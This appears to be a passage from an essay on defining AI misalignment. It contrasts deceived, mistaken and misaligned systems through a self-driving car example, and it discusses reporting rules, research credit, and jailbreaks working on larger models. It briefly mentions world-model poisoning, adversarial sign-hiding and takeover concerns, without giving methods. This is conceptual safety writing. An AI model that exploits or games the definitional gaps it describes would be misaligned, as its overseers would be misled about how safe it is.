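Calling a deceived car misaligned could lead its engineers to fix the wrong part of the system. Even if they retrained the planner or doubled the penalty for running stop signs, a car that gave the sign a probability of 0.02 would still drive on, because its expected penalty would be 4 and the penalty for stopping is 5. Calling a redirected car mistaken would be worse, because the usual remedy for mistakes is a more capable system. Jha and colleagues describe a similar conflict over language models. Fewer false statements would reduce the spread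 of misinformation, but researchers worried about a takeover may object to anything that makes a system more competent without separate safeguards.

The definition of misalignment would also matter under any rule that required developers to report it. Suppose a company has ten crashes in a year. Seven happened because strangers hid signs, two because the world model was poisoned, and one because somebody had cut a penalty in the car's objective. The company would report one crash under Christiano's definition, three under the fuller Google DeepMind definition, and all ten under Task Reliability if a better car would have avoided them. A rule that required companies to report injuries would not depend on the definition, and the company could report before it knew the cause.

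Definitions also affect which research gets credit for making AI safer. Making a sign detector more robust counts as alignment research under Task Reliability but as capability research under the narrow definition. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat robustness differently, listing it among the measures that could keep people from misusing aligned AI. Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers name the source of the harm they are trying to prevent and distinguish the broad ideal of alignment from the proxy an experiment measures.

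These fields could easily neglect deceived agents. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes aside partly because so many people are already making AI more capable. But the jailbreak that may work better on larger models suggests that greater capability does not reliably protect a system from people trying to fool it.

Dai worried that when a researcher who uses the narrow definition writes that alignment is going well, outsiders who know the broad one may conclude that the whole problem is nearly solved. A carmaker could mislead the public in the same way by truthfully announcing that its cars are aligned, even though someone with a mirror can still make them miss an obstacle.
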